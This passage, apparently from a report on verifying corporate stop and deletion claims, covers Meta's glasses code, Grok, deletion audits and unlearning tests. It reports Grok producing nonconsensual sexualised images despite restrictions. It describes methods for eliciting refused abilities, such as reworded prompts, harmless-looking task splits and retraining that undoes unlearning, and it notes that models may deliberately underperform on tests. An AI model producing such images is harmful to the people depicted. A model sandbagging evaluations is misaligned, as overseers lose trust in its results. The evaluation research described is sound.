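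A pledge can be testable without being strict. If IBM had only wanted to stay out of live surveillance, it could have promised not to supply police with any system that identifies people in video. If IBM described the platform accurately, that promise would have allowed the Home Office contract. Critics could then have argued that the promise was too weak, instead of arguing about whether IBM had kept it.

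This version leaves out research, which IBM had also told The Verge it would stop. Public records can rarely test a promise about research, so that promise belongs in a separate sentence with its own method of verification.

### Scoring companies on what they publish

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect the models' weights and report on the models' limits. In 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, scored all 16 companies on these commitments.

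The researchers broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. They searched documents that each company had released by the end of 2024, by hand and with an AI search tool, and gave the company one point for each indicator the documents showed it had met. Two of the researchers independently scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

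The average score was about 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83.3%), and Apple scored lowest, with four (13.3%). Scores were especially low for protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. The paper gives two averages for that commitment, 17% and 22.9%, but only 17% is consistent with its company-level scores.

These scores measure disclosure, not conduct. A company that publishes nothing about its weight security gets a zero, whether it guards its weights well or leaves them unprotected. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and note that companies may have good security reasons for silence. They deliberately excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis so that each company controlled its own score through what it published. Under that rule, an investigation like the one into IBM's contract could not have lowered a score.

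A high score can be misleading too. Fourteen companies got a perfect score for marking AI-generated sound and images, many of them only because they made no models that produce either. Companies also got credit for a positive step even if they did something else that undercut it. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with child safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

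The method would work even less well for a company's claim to have stopped doing something, because a company that has stopped can publish little beyond repeating the claim. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show they had been fulfilled and require companies to report what they have done, for example after six months. For a company that has stopped selling something, that evidence could be the list of contracts in the rewritten IBM pledge.

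### What leaves no public record

Journalists could investigate IBM and Amazon because their customers were government bodies that publish some of what they buy or use. Private companies have no general duty to do the same. If IBM had sold the same kind of platform to a retail chain, no procurement notice would have revealed it. Governments also keep some security contracts secret, and an agency that buys through a reseller may name only the reseller. Meta's shutdown of face recognition on Facebook involved no government customer, so searching contracts would have done little to verify it.

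Internal research is the hardest to detect because it needs no customer. A company could train face-matching models for years on its own chips, with its own staff. Published papers, patent applications or job advertisements for specialists might reveal the work, but a company that wants to hide it can avoid all three. A records search has almost no chance of detecting a project hidden this way, so finding nothing is almost no evidence that the company has stopped. The first public trace might be a sales contract, which would appear only after the company had finished developing the product.

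## Testing products and models for a renounced capability

A company may also reveal hidden work by releasing part of it. Outsiders can take apart the company's app to look for a renounced function, or check whether its online service will still perform one. AI models need further tests, because a model that refuses a request may still be able to carry it out.

### How to inspect published software

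Anyone can download a phone app, and the download contains most of the code that will run on the phone. The code is hard to read in this form, but researchers have tools that make much of it legible. In static analysis, they read the code without running it, looking for the names of software libraries, the text of menus and alerts, database layouts, and files that hold AI models. In dynamic analysis, they run the app and watch what it does, including what it sends over the network. If they keep old versions, they can compare releases to work out when a function appeared or disappeared.

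Neither method can examine code that runs only on the company's servers. The system that Facebook shut down in 2021 matched faces in photos against a database of users who had opted in, so taking apart the Facebook app would have revealed little about it. Users could still see some effects of the shutdown. Facebook stopped suggesting whom to tag, and its automatic image descriptions for blind people, which had named people in about 4% of photos, stopped naming anyone. These changes showed that Meta had withdrawn the service, but not that it had deleted the billion face templates behind it.

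### Meta's smart glasses

Meta's 2021 announcement described a company-wide move away from "broad identification", but Pesenti also wrote in it that Meta would keep exploring on-device face recognition for future products. He said Meta would be public about how it intended to use such technology.

Meta resumed using face recognition on Facebook and Instagram in 2024 to detect scam advertisements that misuse people's faces. Users who need to prove that an account is theirs can also let Meta compare a video selfie with their account photos, according to Meta's *How we are using facial recognition technology on images*. Both uses fit the 2021 announcement, in which Meta listed preventing fraud and regaining access to locked accounts among the purposes it still supported.

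A reported plan for Meta's smart glasses went further, as it would let wearers identify people and get information about them through Meta's AI assistant. The New York Times described the plan in February 2026, in an article the Oman Observer republished as *Meta to add facial recognition technology to its smart glasses* (2026). Four people involved said the feature, known internally as "Name Tag", could arrive that year. Meta was considering whether Name Tag should recognise only people the wearer was connected to on a Meta platform, or also strangers with public accounts. In an internal document from May 2025, Meta wrote that it would launch the feature "during a dynamic political environment" in which likely critics would be busy with other concerns. Meta replied that it was "still thinking through options".

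On 4 June 2026 WIRED reported finding the feature's code in Meta AI, the phone app that accompanies the glasses. More than 50 million phones had the app, though most of them probably weren't paired with glasses, since the manufacturer sold a little over seven million pairs in 2025. Meta had reportedly added core components of the feature as early as January (Android Authority, 2026). Earlier versions of the app included a "Connections" menu that suggested users "remember the people you met", according to Engadget's *Wired found code for an unreleased facial recognition feature*.

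The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, confirmed the discovery with its own static analysis. Once someone activated the feature, the code would convert each face the glasses captured into a faceprint of 2,048 numbers and compare it with those in the user's database. Another researcher got part of the system to work by connecting a phone to a computer in debug mode, a setting meant for developers, and adding a face to the app's database with a few commands. The glasses then detected that face when it came into view.

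This last test was the most informative because it showed that the parts worked together well enough to recognise a particular face. Finding the code alone would not have shown this, since an app may contain abandoned fragments, and a library with "face" in its name might only detect faces without identifying anyone. The test did not show that Meta was using the parts on customers, and a security researcher who reviewed the code for WIRED found that no part of the feature was running or sending biometric data to Meta's servers.

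Meta removed the code the day after WIRED's report. The version of the app from the day of the report had several libraries explicitly named for face recognition, and the version released on 5 June had none, according to Ars Technica's *One day after discovery, Meta pulls facial recognition code* (2026). EFF found that the "Person recognized" alerts, the AI models and the faceprint databases were also gone.

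Meta's spokespeople said the feature was exploratory. "Nothing has shipped to consumers and no final decision has been made," one told Engadget, adding that Meta was not building a central face database. Meta had not released a feature that customers could use, but it had put the code on millions of their phones. Constantin (2026), in *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app*, reported that Meta had also said the software "does not exist" and had denied that the article prompted the removal.

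The code could not show whether the project was exploratory, because a company might write the same code for an experiment or a launch. The internal document is better evidence on that point. Its phrase "we will launch" sounds more definite than exploration, although plans change. The code also could not show whether Meta's servers would later have supplied names or faceprints, or what Meta had collected in internal tests. WIRED asked Meta what had happened to any such data and whether the feature would return, but Meta would not answer either question.

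Its removal established even less about whether Meta had stopped. It showed only that one release of one app no longer contained the components researchers had identified. Meta could still have the source code, the trained models and the team, and if so, it might be able to restart in the time it takes to publish another update. Nor did Meta claim to have stopped. *Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that on 9 July Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said the company was exploring several uses of face recognition in its glasses, including helping people with impaired vision.

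The glasses project did not clearly break Meta's 2021 promise. Meta had shut down a face recognition system on Facebook and had openly reserved the right to explore the technology on devices. A feature that identifies passers-by is hard to reconcile with a move away from broad identification, and distributing its code quietly seems to conflict with the promise to be public about intended uses. But that promise covered only intended uses, and Meta could answer that it had not yet settled on one.

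A clean result may only mean that no one has found or reported the code yet. Anyone could download the first components from about January, and the New York Times described the project in February, but the discovery did not become public until June. The lack of a report in May was therefore poor evidence that the app contained no face recognition code.

### Testing a live service again and again

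An outsider can test an online service by asking it for what the company says it no longer provides. One success shows that the function still works, at least for that user on that day. A refusal is much weaker evidence that the function is gone, because another user, or the same user with different wording, might succeed.

In summer 2025 xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, introduced an image generator with a "spicy mode" for adult content. By January 2026 people were using it to undress women in photographs. On 14 January the company said it had taken "technological measures to prevent the Grok account" from editing images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. The change applied to all users of the social network X, including paying subscribers, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026).

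AI Forensics, a European non-profit, examined what users were making with Grok in the middle of that month. Euronews' *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (2026) reports that the group found nudity or sexual activity in an overwhelming majority of the content. That alone didn't contradict the announcement, which covered only real people. The group also found that Grok could still produce sexualised images of individuals, which was more relevant.

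Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes how nine reporters tested Grok with a series of prompts after the new limits came in. According to a summary by the security company Malwarebytes, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts (82%) in the first round. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had said that the person in the photo was vulnerable or would be humiliated. In a later round, Grok complied with 29 of 43 prompts (67%), even when reporters said the subjects had not consented.

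The reporters also tried the same prompts on chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta, which refused them. The refusals showed that a chatbot could recognise these requests as abusive and decline. If every chatbot had complied, xAI could have argued that the prompts were too ambiguous to block.

It is less clear whether Grok improved between the rounds. With samples this small, chance alone would produce a gap as large as that between 82% and 67% at least one time in ten. The reporters also began testing after the announcement, so their figures can't show how much difference the restriction made. Measuring that would have required running the same prompts before 14 January.

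The restriction seemed to have some effect. The Independent reported that Grok's public account on X was no longer producing as many sexualised images, although the chatbot still made them when asked. xAI's statement referred to "the Grok account", so obtaining such images by another route might not contradict it, even though many readers would have thought the company was withdrawing the function altogether. xAI answered Reuters' questions with the stock reply "Legacy Media Lies" and did not offer this defence.

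A more systematic test would start from a list of every way to reach the function, such as the public account, the app, the website and the interface for software developers. The testers would write their prompts in advance and send the same ones through each route, before and after the date of the claimed stop. They would send each prompt several times, because image generators are partly random and may refuse a request once and grant it the next time. They would also need photographs of people who had agreed to the test. Even with these precautions, testers cannot lawfully test some functions. In most countries, for example, producing sexual images of children is a crime whatever the purpose.

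The number of prompts determines how small a failure rate the test can detect. If a service wrongly grants a fraction f of requests, and each request is independent, the chance that it refuses all n requests is (1 − f)^n. If Grok had refused all 55 prompts in the first round, the reporters could have said with 95% confidence that it granted fewer than about 5.3% of requests like theirs. To bring that limit below 1%, they would have needed 299 refusals in a row. Even then, the service could have granted almost 10,000 of every million such requests.

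Real users don't choose their requests at random. Someone who wants a forbidden image will keep rewording the prompt until it works, then perhaps tell others how. A tester should therefore report both how often ordinary requests succeed and whether a determined person can succeed at all.

### Whether a model lacks an ability or only refuses to use it

Even if Grok had refused every prompt, the underlying model might still have been able to make the images. Reliable refusal may be enough when a company has promised only to withdraw a service, but it doesn't show that a model cannot do something. For example, a chatbot that declines to name the person in a photograph may still recognise them.

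A model may fail at a task for three quite different reasons. It may never have learned the task, because the developer left the relevant material out of its training. It may have learned the task and then lost it, because the developer adjusted the weights to remove the ability, a process that researchers call unlearning. Or it may still have the ability but refuse, because the developer trained it to decline or put a filter around it. Ordinary questions can't distinguish these cases, so evaluators put the model under more pressure:

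| Why the model fails | Reworded and persistent requests | Brief retraining on the subject |
|---|---|---|
| It refuses | Often bring the ability out | Usually restores it quickly |
| The developer removed the ability | Sometimes bring it out | Often restores it quickly |
| It never learned | Don't help, unless the request supplies the missing knowledge | Teaches it slowly, as it would any beginner |

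Evaluators look for refusal by asking the same thing in many ways, breaking the task into harmless-looking parts, or using a version of the model from before the developer trained it to refuse. They also compare its score with random guessing, which should get about 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options. A score well below that is suspicious, because avoiding the right answer so often takes some knowledge.

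Retraining helps evaluators tell whether a model has lost an ability or the ability is just hard to reach. They take a copy of the model, adjust its weights with a small amount of material on the subject, and test it again. Improvement alone is weak evidence that the ability remained, since almost any model can learn something new from enough examples. Evaluators therefore train a similar model that never learned the subject on the same material and compare how quickly the two improve. If the tested model recovers the ability after 50 rounds of adjustment and the comparison model needs 5,000 to learn it, the tested model had almost certainly kept some of it.

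In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) took models that were supposed to have lost a set of facts and retrained them on some of those facts. They then tested the models on the remaining facts, which could not be worked out from the first group. The models regained 88% of the accuracy they had before the removal. They could not have learned these answers from the retraining, which did not include them, so they must have retained them.

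A larger comparison suggests that this weakness is common. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested leading methods for removing harmful abilities from language models against 11 kinds of attack. Five changed only the model's input, and six changed its weights or internal signals. Retraining could undo the removal within 16 steps, where a step is one adjustment of the weights after a small batch of examples.

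The study also found that the results of attacks on a model's internals could predict how well it would withstand attacks that used only inputs, and tended to underestimate its resistance. This helps a verifier, who can't try every possible prompt. If brief retraining fails to restore an ability, clever prompting is less likely to succeed.

Models that never learned a subject are much harder to teach it later. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-weight language models from scratch on data filtered to remove text about biological threats. They then tried to teach the models the subject, using up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this training substantially, and did so more than ten times better than models protected by existing methods that developers apply after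 training. The filtering did not measurably harm the models' unrelated abilities.

The two studies used different models and training settings, so withstanding 10,000 steps instead of 16 does not mean the filtered models were 625 times as robust. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were also small by commercial standards, and larger ones might be better at inferring what the filter removed. Still, the results suggest that retraining can meaningfully test a developer's claim that a model never learned something.

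The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone gave it to them, for example through a search tool. So a product may have an ability that the model alone lacks. A verifier should test the model alone and also test the product with the same tools and documents its users would have.

Retraining a model requires more access than asking it questions. Anyone can retrain a model whose weights are public. For a private model, the developer has to let evaluators work with the weights on its premises or provide a service that retrains the model for them. Without either, outsiders may be able to show that the model still has a capability, but they can do little to show that the capability is gone. Even with more access, some doubt remains, because a model may deliberately underperform on a test or its developer may make it underperform.

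### What a passed test covers

A passed test applies only to the version of the product tested, the date of the test, and the amount of effort the testers made. Versions can change quickly. Meta's app contained face recognition code on a Thursday but not on the Friday, and the code could have reappeared just as fast.

Testers can record an app's version number and keep a copy of the app. For a model's weights, they can compute a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one number in the file. If the company later shows them a file with a different hash, their result may no longer apply. People who test an online service never see the file, so they have to either rely on the company to tell them which version is running or repeat the test often enough that they would probably notice a change before long.

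Effort is harder to summarise, but a verifier can at least describe it. A useful report on an image service might read:

Between 2 and 13 March, four testers spent 160 hours on version 5.1 of the model. They sent 299 prompts, fixed in advance, through the website and the app, and none produced a sexualised image of a real person. In a further 60 hours of unrestricted attempts, they produced two. They had no access to the weights and did not test whether retraining would make such images easier to obtain.

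A customer can learn from this report that ordinary requests are unlikely to work, and a regulator can learn that the model still has the ability. Another team could use the report to repeat the work on version 5.2. It doesn't cover models the company hasn't released, or older copies of this model that may still have abilities the developer later removed.

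## Confirming that data and models have been deleted

A company can promise to delete those older copies, and the data behind them, but deletion is one of the hardest claims to check. Copying a file leaves the original unchanged, so an inspector can't tell from the original whether anyone has copied it. If an inspector had watched Meta erase a billion face templates, they would have learned only that one set was gone. A nuclear inspector who sees a state dilute a kilogram of enriched uranium can subtract a kilogram from the state's known stock, but data has no fixed stock to subtract from.

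Even a single copy of a file may survive deletion, because most computers only mark its space as free and leave the contents on the drive until something else overwrites them. Companies can make deletion faster by encrypting every copy with the same key from the start, since destroying the key makes all the copies unreadable at once. The verifier then has to find out whether anyone kept the key, which is short enough to write on a piece of paper, or made an unencrypted copy of the data.

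### What a deletion audit checks

Suppose a regulator has ordered a face recognition company to delete a collection of photographs, and an auditor has to check whether it did. The auditor starts with a data map, which should list every system that stored or used the photographs. This is the baseline declaration for a deletion. The company could leave something off the map, so the auditor compares it with other evidence, such as cloud storage bills, which would show whether the company is paying to store more than it has listed.

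The auditor needs to check backups separately because computers make them automatically. Removing one collection from an old backup can be difficult, so companies often wait for the whole backup to expire. In that case the auditor needs the expiry dates and has to come back after the last one.

The company also sends copies of the photographs to processors, which handle data on its behalf, and to recipients such as customers or research partners, which may use them for their own purposes. Contracts and transfer records help the auditor find these copies. The company can order a processor to delete its copy, but it may not have that power over a recipient.

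The auditor also has to check what the company made from the photographs, such as face templates, merged databases and trained models. If the company recorded which data went into each model, the auditor can trace the models that used the photographs. Without those records, even an honest company may not know what it has to delete.

System logs can show when someone ran the deletion commands and whether anyone exported the photographs beforehand. The company would need to explain a large export in the week before the deletion. An administrator may be able to edit the company's own logs, so the cloud provider's records are better evidence.

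The auditor can also pick some photographs at random before the deletion and search for them afterwards. If a few per cent of the photographs survived, scattered at random, a modest sample would probably include one, as with the falsified server racks. But data usually survives in bulk, for example in a forgotten backup of the whole collection, so it is more important to search everywhere than to search for many photographs. Searching for one photograph could expose that backup, but even a search for 10,000 would miss it if it didn't cover the right drive.

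At the end, someone at the company signs a certificate of deletion. The certificate makes it easier to punish a lie, but adds no evidence beyond what the signer knows. In several of the best-known cases, the audit consisted of little more than this certificate.

### The certificates that Facebook accepted

In 2014 and 2015 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at Cambridge University, supplied the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica with data on about 30 million American Facebook users. Kogan had gathered the data through a personality quiz, and passing it on broke Facebook's rules. After The Guardian reported this in December 2015, Facebook told Kogan and Cambridge Analytica to delete the data.

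The US securities regulator later accused Facebook of misleading investors. According to its complaint (SEC, 2019), Kogan and Cambridge Analytica at first acknowledged sharing only personality scores, and Cambridge Analytica said it had deleted what it received. Six months later, Kogan signed a certificate disclosing that he had also handed over names, birthdays, locations and page likes. Facebook had therefore received an assurance of deletion before it knew what data had been shared.

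In April 2017 Cambridge Analytica's chief executive, Alexander Nix, signed a certificate stating that all the data had been "permanently deleted and destroyed from both active and redundant storage". In March 2018 Facebook's deputy general counsel wrote in *Suspending Cambridge Analytica and SCL Group From Facebook* (Grewal, 2018) that Cambridge Analytica, Kogan and another recipient, Christopher Wylie, had all certified destruction, but that Facebook had since received reports that some data remained.

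Britain's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, obtained search warrants and inspected the equipment itself instead of relying on the certificates. In its final letter to Parliament, the ICO (2020) reported examining 42 laptops and computers, 31 servers and 700 terabytes of data. Cambridge Analytica's staff had apparently searched the servers by keyword in early 2016 and deleted what they found. Around the time Nix signed in April 2017, they ran scripts to delete data that the first deletion had missed, including a database called "kogan_import", backup files and data in Amazon's cloud.

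The second may have missed some too. The ICO found excerpts of what appeared to be Kogan's data among the materials it recovered, and more data in personal Gmail accounts. It couldn't always tell whether a file had come from Kogan. Cambridge Analytica had also merged the data into a larger voter database and used it to calculate new scores for the people in that database, so deleting the original files would not have removed everything derived from them.

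Nix may have believed his certificate. Internal emails showed staff trying to work out whether they had deleted the data and its derivatives, and unsure how well the process had worked. An executive who relies on such staff can sign a false statement believing it is true. The threat of punishment deters lying but does little to prevent such mistakes.

Regulators nevertheless used certificates again. The ICO required the people and organisations it had contacted to certify that they had deleted their data. In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, announced proposed settlements in which Kogan and Nix agreed to delete or destroy the personal information they had collected, according to an FTC press release. The ICO's certificates at least followed a long forensic search, so the regulator had some idea of what the signatories might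 have.

### The Street View disks that Google overlooked

Between 2007 and 2010, the cars that photographed streets for Google also recorded data from people's Wi-Fi networks, including email addresses and passwords. Google signed an undertaking with the ICO in November 2010 and was supposed to delete the British data that December.

On 27 July 2012, Google told the ICO that it still had some of its Street View payload data, according to the Society for Computers and Law's notice *Google’s Street View and the ICO* (2012). Vinograd (2012) quoted an apology from Google's privacy counsel, Peter Fleischer, who called the data a "small portion" of what the company had meant to delete. Inside Privacy's *Google contacts ICO stating that it still holds some Street View payload* listed ten other countries from which Google still had data, including France, Ireland and Australia.

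Google had found the data by physically inspecting and re-scanning thousands of Street View disks in its inventory, according to Fleischer's letter, quoted in EDRi's *Google still holds data unlawfully obtained by StreetView*. If Google or an auditor had done this in 2010, they would probably have found the mistake then. No outsider discovered it, although the ICO had reopened its wider investigation a few months before Google's admission.

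The ICO told Google to keep the British data so that the regulator could examine it. Investigators often need such data to establish what a company collected, even though the people it describes want it deleted. The British data filled four disks, according to TechRadar's *Information Commissioner hits Google over Street View*. In June 2013 the ICO ordered Google to delete it within 35 days and to report any further disks it found (SCL's *Street View*, 2013).

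The duty to report more disks was sensible because the inventory might have been incomplete. But the ICO relied heavily on Google's word. TechWeekEurope's *Exposed* cites a freedom-of-information reply showing that the ICO had not followed up Google's claims that it had contained the data and never used it.

### Clearview AI and faces without a country

Unlike Clearview AI, Google knew which country each disk came from. Clearview, an American company, collects photographs of faces from the web and sells a service that searches them. In October 2021 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) ordered it to destroy all the images and face templates it had collected from people in Australia. Clearview had 90 days to do so and confirm it in writing. At the time, it had more than three billion images from around the world.

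Clearview's founder, Hoan Ton-That, later said it was impossible to tell whether any of the images showed an Australian citizen or resident, according to InnovationAus' *OAIC won’t pursue Clearview AI further on privacy breach*. Biometric Update's *Clearview denies jurisdiction of French regulator in response to €20M fine* reported that he made a similar argument about residents of France. If he was right, Clearview could not carry out either order without deleting images of many other people, and no auditor could confirm that it had deleted exactly the right ones.

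Ton-That overstated a real problem. Clearview stored the web address of each image and often other details of the page, so it could have made a start by deleting photographs from Australian local newspapers or school websites. This would have missed photographs of Australians on international sites such as Facebook and deleted some of foreign visitors.

A verifier could also have recruited Australian residents and searched for their faces. Clearview had already run similar searches for people who asked to opt out, making a template from a photograph they sent in and looking for matches. If the verifier found recent photographs that volunteers had posted from Australia, Clearview would have had to explain them. Finding no matches would prove much less, because Clearview handled opt-outs by blocking a person's images from appearing in results rather than deleting them. The verifier would need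 to search the stored database directly, not just through the product.

Clearview's opt-out process also shows how permanent deletion can make it harder to exclude a person's data later. Clearview kept the facial template of each person who opted out so that it could recognise and exclude new photographs of them. Australia ordered it to destroy those templates as well. Without them, Clearview could not have recognised the same faces when its software next found them, so it could have complied only by changing how it collected images.

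Clearview challenged the Australian order in a tribunal, which found that the company had broken privacy law. Clearview withdrew from the case in August 2023, before the tribunal decided on remedies, so the original order stayed in force. Privacy Commissioner Carly Kind announced in OAIC's *Statement on Clearview AI* (2024) that she was "not satisfied that further action is warranted", after considering whether to devote more resources to a company that other regulators had already investigated. She did not find that Clearview had deleted anything, so her decision doesn't show whether it had.

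France's regulator put the burden of proof on Clearview. In October 2022 it fined the company €20 million and gave it two months to comply and prove it. Clearview sent no proof, so the regulator treated it as non-compliant and imposed another €5.2 million penalty, according to the EDPB's *Facial recognition*. A verifier can enforce a rule like this without access to a company's servers, but the penalty doesn't reveal what is on them.

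In Britain, the ICO fined Clearview £7.5 million and issued an enforcement notice in May 2022, and more than four years later the parties were still arguing about jurisdiction. A tribunal ruled largely for the regulator in October 2025, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). Clearview appealed again, and *Six members of 11KBW in the Court of Appeal on territorial scope* (Crane, 2026) announced a hearing for the week of 19 October 2026. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports that Clearview argued a deletion order could end its business. A company with that much at stake has a strong motive to keep its data, so a verifier should want more than a signed statement.

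### Orders to delete models

Deleting photographs has little effect on a model already trained on them, so the FTC has ordered some companies to delete the models too. One of the earliest such orders, in 2021, required Everalbum to delete face recognition models trained on pictures from its photo storage app, Ever.

The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave Everalbum 30 days to delete the photographs and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts. The company had 90 days to delete face templates made without users' consent, along with any model or algorithm developed "in whole or in part" from the biometric information of Ever's users. This phrase is broad enough that a model could have to be deleted because of a single user's photograph. The FTC therefore did not have to decide how much each picture had contributed to a model, but identifying the models to delete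 depended on Everalbum's training records.

The FTC's order required Everalbum to confirm each deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. Everalbum could keep material that another law or a court required it to preserve, but had to describe what it kept and why. The FTC could require the company to produce more records and sworn reports within ten days, interview willing staff and pose as a customer. These powers would have allowed a serious audit, but the order did not require the FTC to use them, and it did not provide for an independent auditor.

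Later orders applied the remedy to other kinds of company. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo settled a case over a weight-loss app that had collected children's data without proper parental consent. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid settled a case over a face recognition system that had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. Rite Aid also had to tell outside companies that had received its images to delete them, and had to ask them for written confirmation. Its order therefore covers recipients better than the Everalbum order did.

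| Company | What it had to delete, or said it had deleted | Who vouched for the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, 2021 | Photos, face templates and models | Everalbum, under oath |
| WW and Kurbo, 2022 | Children's data and models built from it | The companies, under oath |
| Rite Aid, 2023 | Customer images and models built from them | Rite Aid, under oath; recipients in writing |
| Clarifai, 2026 | OkCupid photos and models trained on them | Clarifai, to the FTC and a congresswoman's office |

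Unlike the other companies in this section, Clarifai was not ordered to delete anything. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave it nearly three million users' photographs for training face recognition. The FTC settled with OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group in March 2026 and prohibited them from misrepresenting how they collect and disclose personal data, according to Bloomberg Government's *Match Group, OkCupid Reach FTC Agreement on Data Protection* (2026). The FTC did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing.

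On 7 April Clarifai certified to the FTC that it had deleted the data. Nine days later, it told the office of Representative Lori Trahan that it had also deleted any models trained on the data and had not shared the data with anyone else, according to The Star's *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* pointed out that the company had not said how long the models were in use. An auditor would want to know that, and also whether any customer had received a copy of the models or Clarifai had built newer models from them, which it could have done many times in twelve years.

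The FTC may be losing interest in this remedy. Hughes and Whitford (2026) reported in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* that, on the day of the OkCupid settlement, Commissioner Mark Meador said people view deleting data and algorithms as among "the more extreme measures".

### Pirated books and data brokers

The AI company Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion for downloading their books from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. It also agreed to destroy the files and any copies made from them, except where the law required it to preserve evidence, and to confirm the destruction in writing. The settlement did not require it to delete any models. The judge had already ruled that training on books could be fair use, but treated keeping a permanent library of pirated books as a separate matter.

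This makes the deletion claim narrower and somewhat easier to check. Library Genesis lists a hash for each of its files, so an auditor with access to Anthropic's storage could search for exact matches without reading any books or touching any weights. The search would miss books that engineers had converted to plain text, so the auditor would have to compare passages to find those. Even after deleting the files, Anthropic could easily download them again from a pirate library, so deletion guards against future use only to the extent that Anthropic has reasons not to do so.

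California's Delete Act, passed in 2023, goes further towards routine checking. It covers data brokers, companies that sell personal information about people they have no direct relationship with. Residents can use a single state website to ask every registered broker to delete their data. Since August 2026, brokers have had to collect these requests at least every 45 days, delete the matching records and tell their contractors to do the same.

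From January 2028, an independent auditor must examine each broker's compliance every three years. The broker must keep the report for six years and give it to the state privacy agency on request. An auditor could test compliance by filing deletion requests for volunteers known to be in the broker's records, then searching for them in the databases of the broker and its contractors. An auditor who only reviews the broker's written procedures is unlikely to detect violations.

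### Proving that a device has been wiped

Cryptographers have tried to replace the signed certificate with proof that a company can't fake. In *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*, Perito and Tsudik (2010) proposed filling a device's entire memory with new data so that no old data could remain. The verifier sends the device as much random data as it can hold, and the device then proves that it stored all the data, for example by sending it back.

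The reason this works is that random data can't be compressed. Suppose the memory holds m bits and a cheating device secretly keeps s bits of its old contents. It then has only m − s bits in which to store a random string of m bits. Those m − s bits can represent at most 2^(m−s) different strings, out of 2^m that the verifier might have sent, so the device can return the right answer with a probability of at most

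2^(m−s) / 2^m = 2^(−s)

A device that keeps only 20 bits, less than three letters of text, has about a one-in-a-million chance of passing, and one that keeps an entire model has virtually no chance.

The guarantee depends on the verifier knowing the true size of the memory. Solid-state drives contain spare space that ordinary software can't see, plausibly about 7% of the advertised capacity. On a two-terabyte drive, that would be 140 gigabytes, enough for a model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each. Hiding a model there would require altering the drive's internal software, which a determined cheat might do. The device must also be unable to communicate with other devices during the test, since it could otherwise store the random data elsewhere and fetch it when asked.

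The method is practical for a small device in a sealed box but slow for a data centre. Sending one petabyte (1,000 terabytes) over a connection of 100 gigabits per second takes about 22 hours, and returning it takes just as long. Several later designs reduce the traffic by having the device run a computation that needs its whole memory. None of these designs rules out a copy that left the device before the test began.

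Quantum physics offers a way to deal with copies, because no one can copy an unknown quantum state. *Quantum Encryption with Certified Deletion* (Broadbent and Islam, 2020) describes an encrypted message that the recipient can prove they have deleted. The sender prepares a series of quantum particles, each in one of two incompatible settings, and keeps secret which setting each particle is in. Particles in one setting carry random bits that scramble the message, and those in the other serve as checks.

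To delete the message, the recipient measures every particle in the second setting and sends back the results. This gives the right answers for the check particles but destroys the bits on the others. The sender compares the answers for the check particles with the expected ones. If they match, the recipient almost certainly can't recover the message, even if someone later reveals the key.

The proof is very strong, but it applies only to a recipient who has not yet read the message. A firm that stores encrypted files might one day use it. Clearview couldn't, because it has ordinary copies of its photographs and has already processed them. A company that has trained a model on the data couldn't use it either. The recipient would also need equipment that can preserve fragile quantum states until deletion, which is very difficult for long periods or large files.

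### Testing whether a model has forgotten

When a company says it has removed someone's data from a model, the verifier can look for effects of that data in the model's behaviour. *Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Sommer, Song and colleagues, 2020) describes a test in which each participating user adds a private pattern, such as a few coloured pixels, to some of their images before submitting them, and gives those images a chosen wrong label. A model trained on them learns to produce that label for images with the pattern. After asking for deletion, the user sends the model new images with the pattern and counts how often it returns the wrong label.

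For example, suppose the model sorts images into ten categories. The chosen label might come up 10% of the time by chance if the model was never trained on the planted images, and 80% of the time if they still affect it. The user sends 30 images and accuses the company if the label appears at least 12 times. With these figures, an honest company has roughly a 1 in 65,000 chance of being falsely accused, and a company that kept the data has an even smaller chance of escaping detection. Sommer and colleagues reported that both error rates were below one in a thousand with 30 queries when 5% of users took part and altered half of their images.

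Few other tests of deletion give such clear error rates, and this one needs only the ability to use the model. But users have to plant the patterns before training, so it would not have helped OkCupid's customers, who didn't know where their photographs had gone. The test can also fail if the company notices the patterns, because it could filter them out or train the model to ignore them while keeping everything else the model learned. The company could also delete the data from the public model while keeping an older version in-house.

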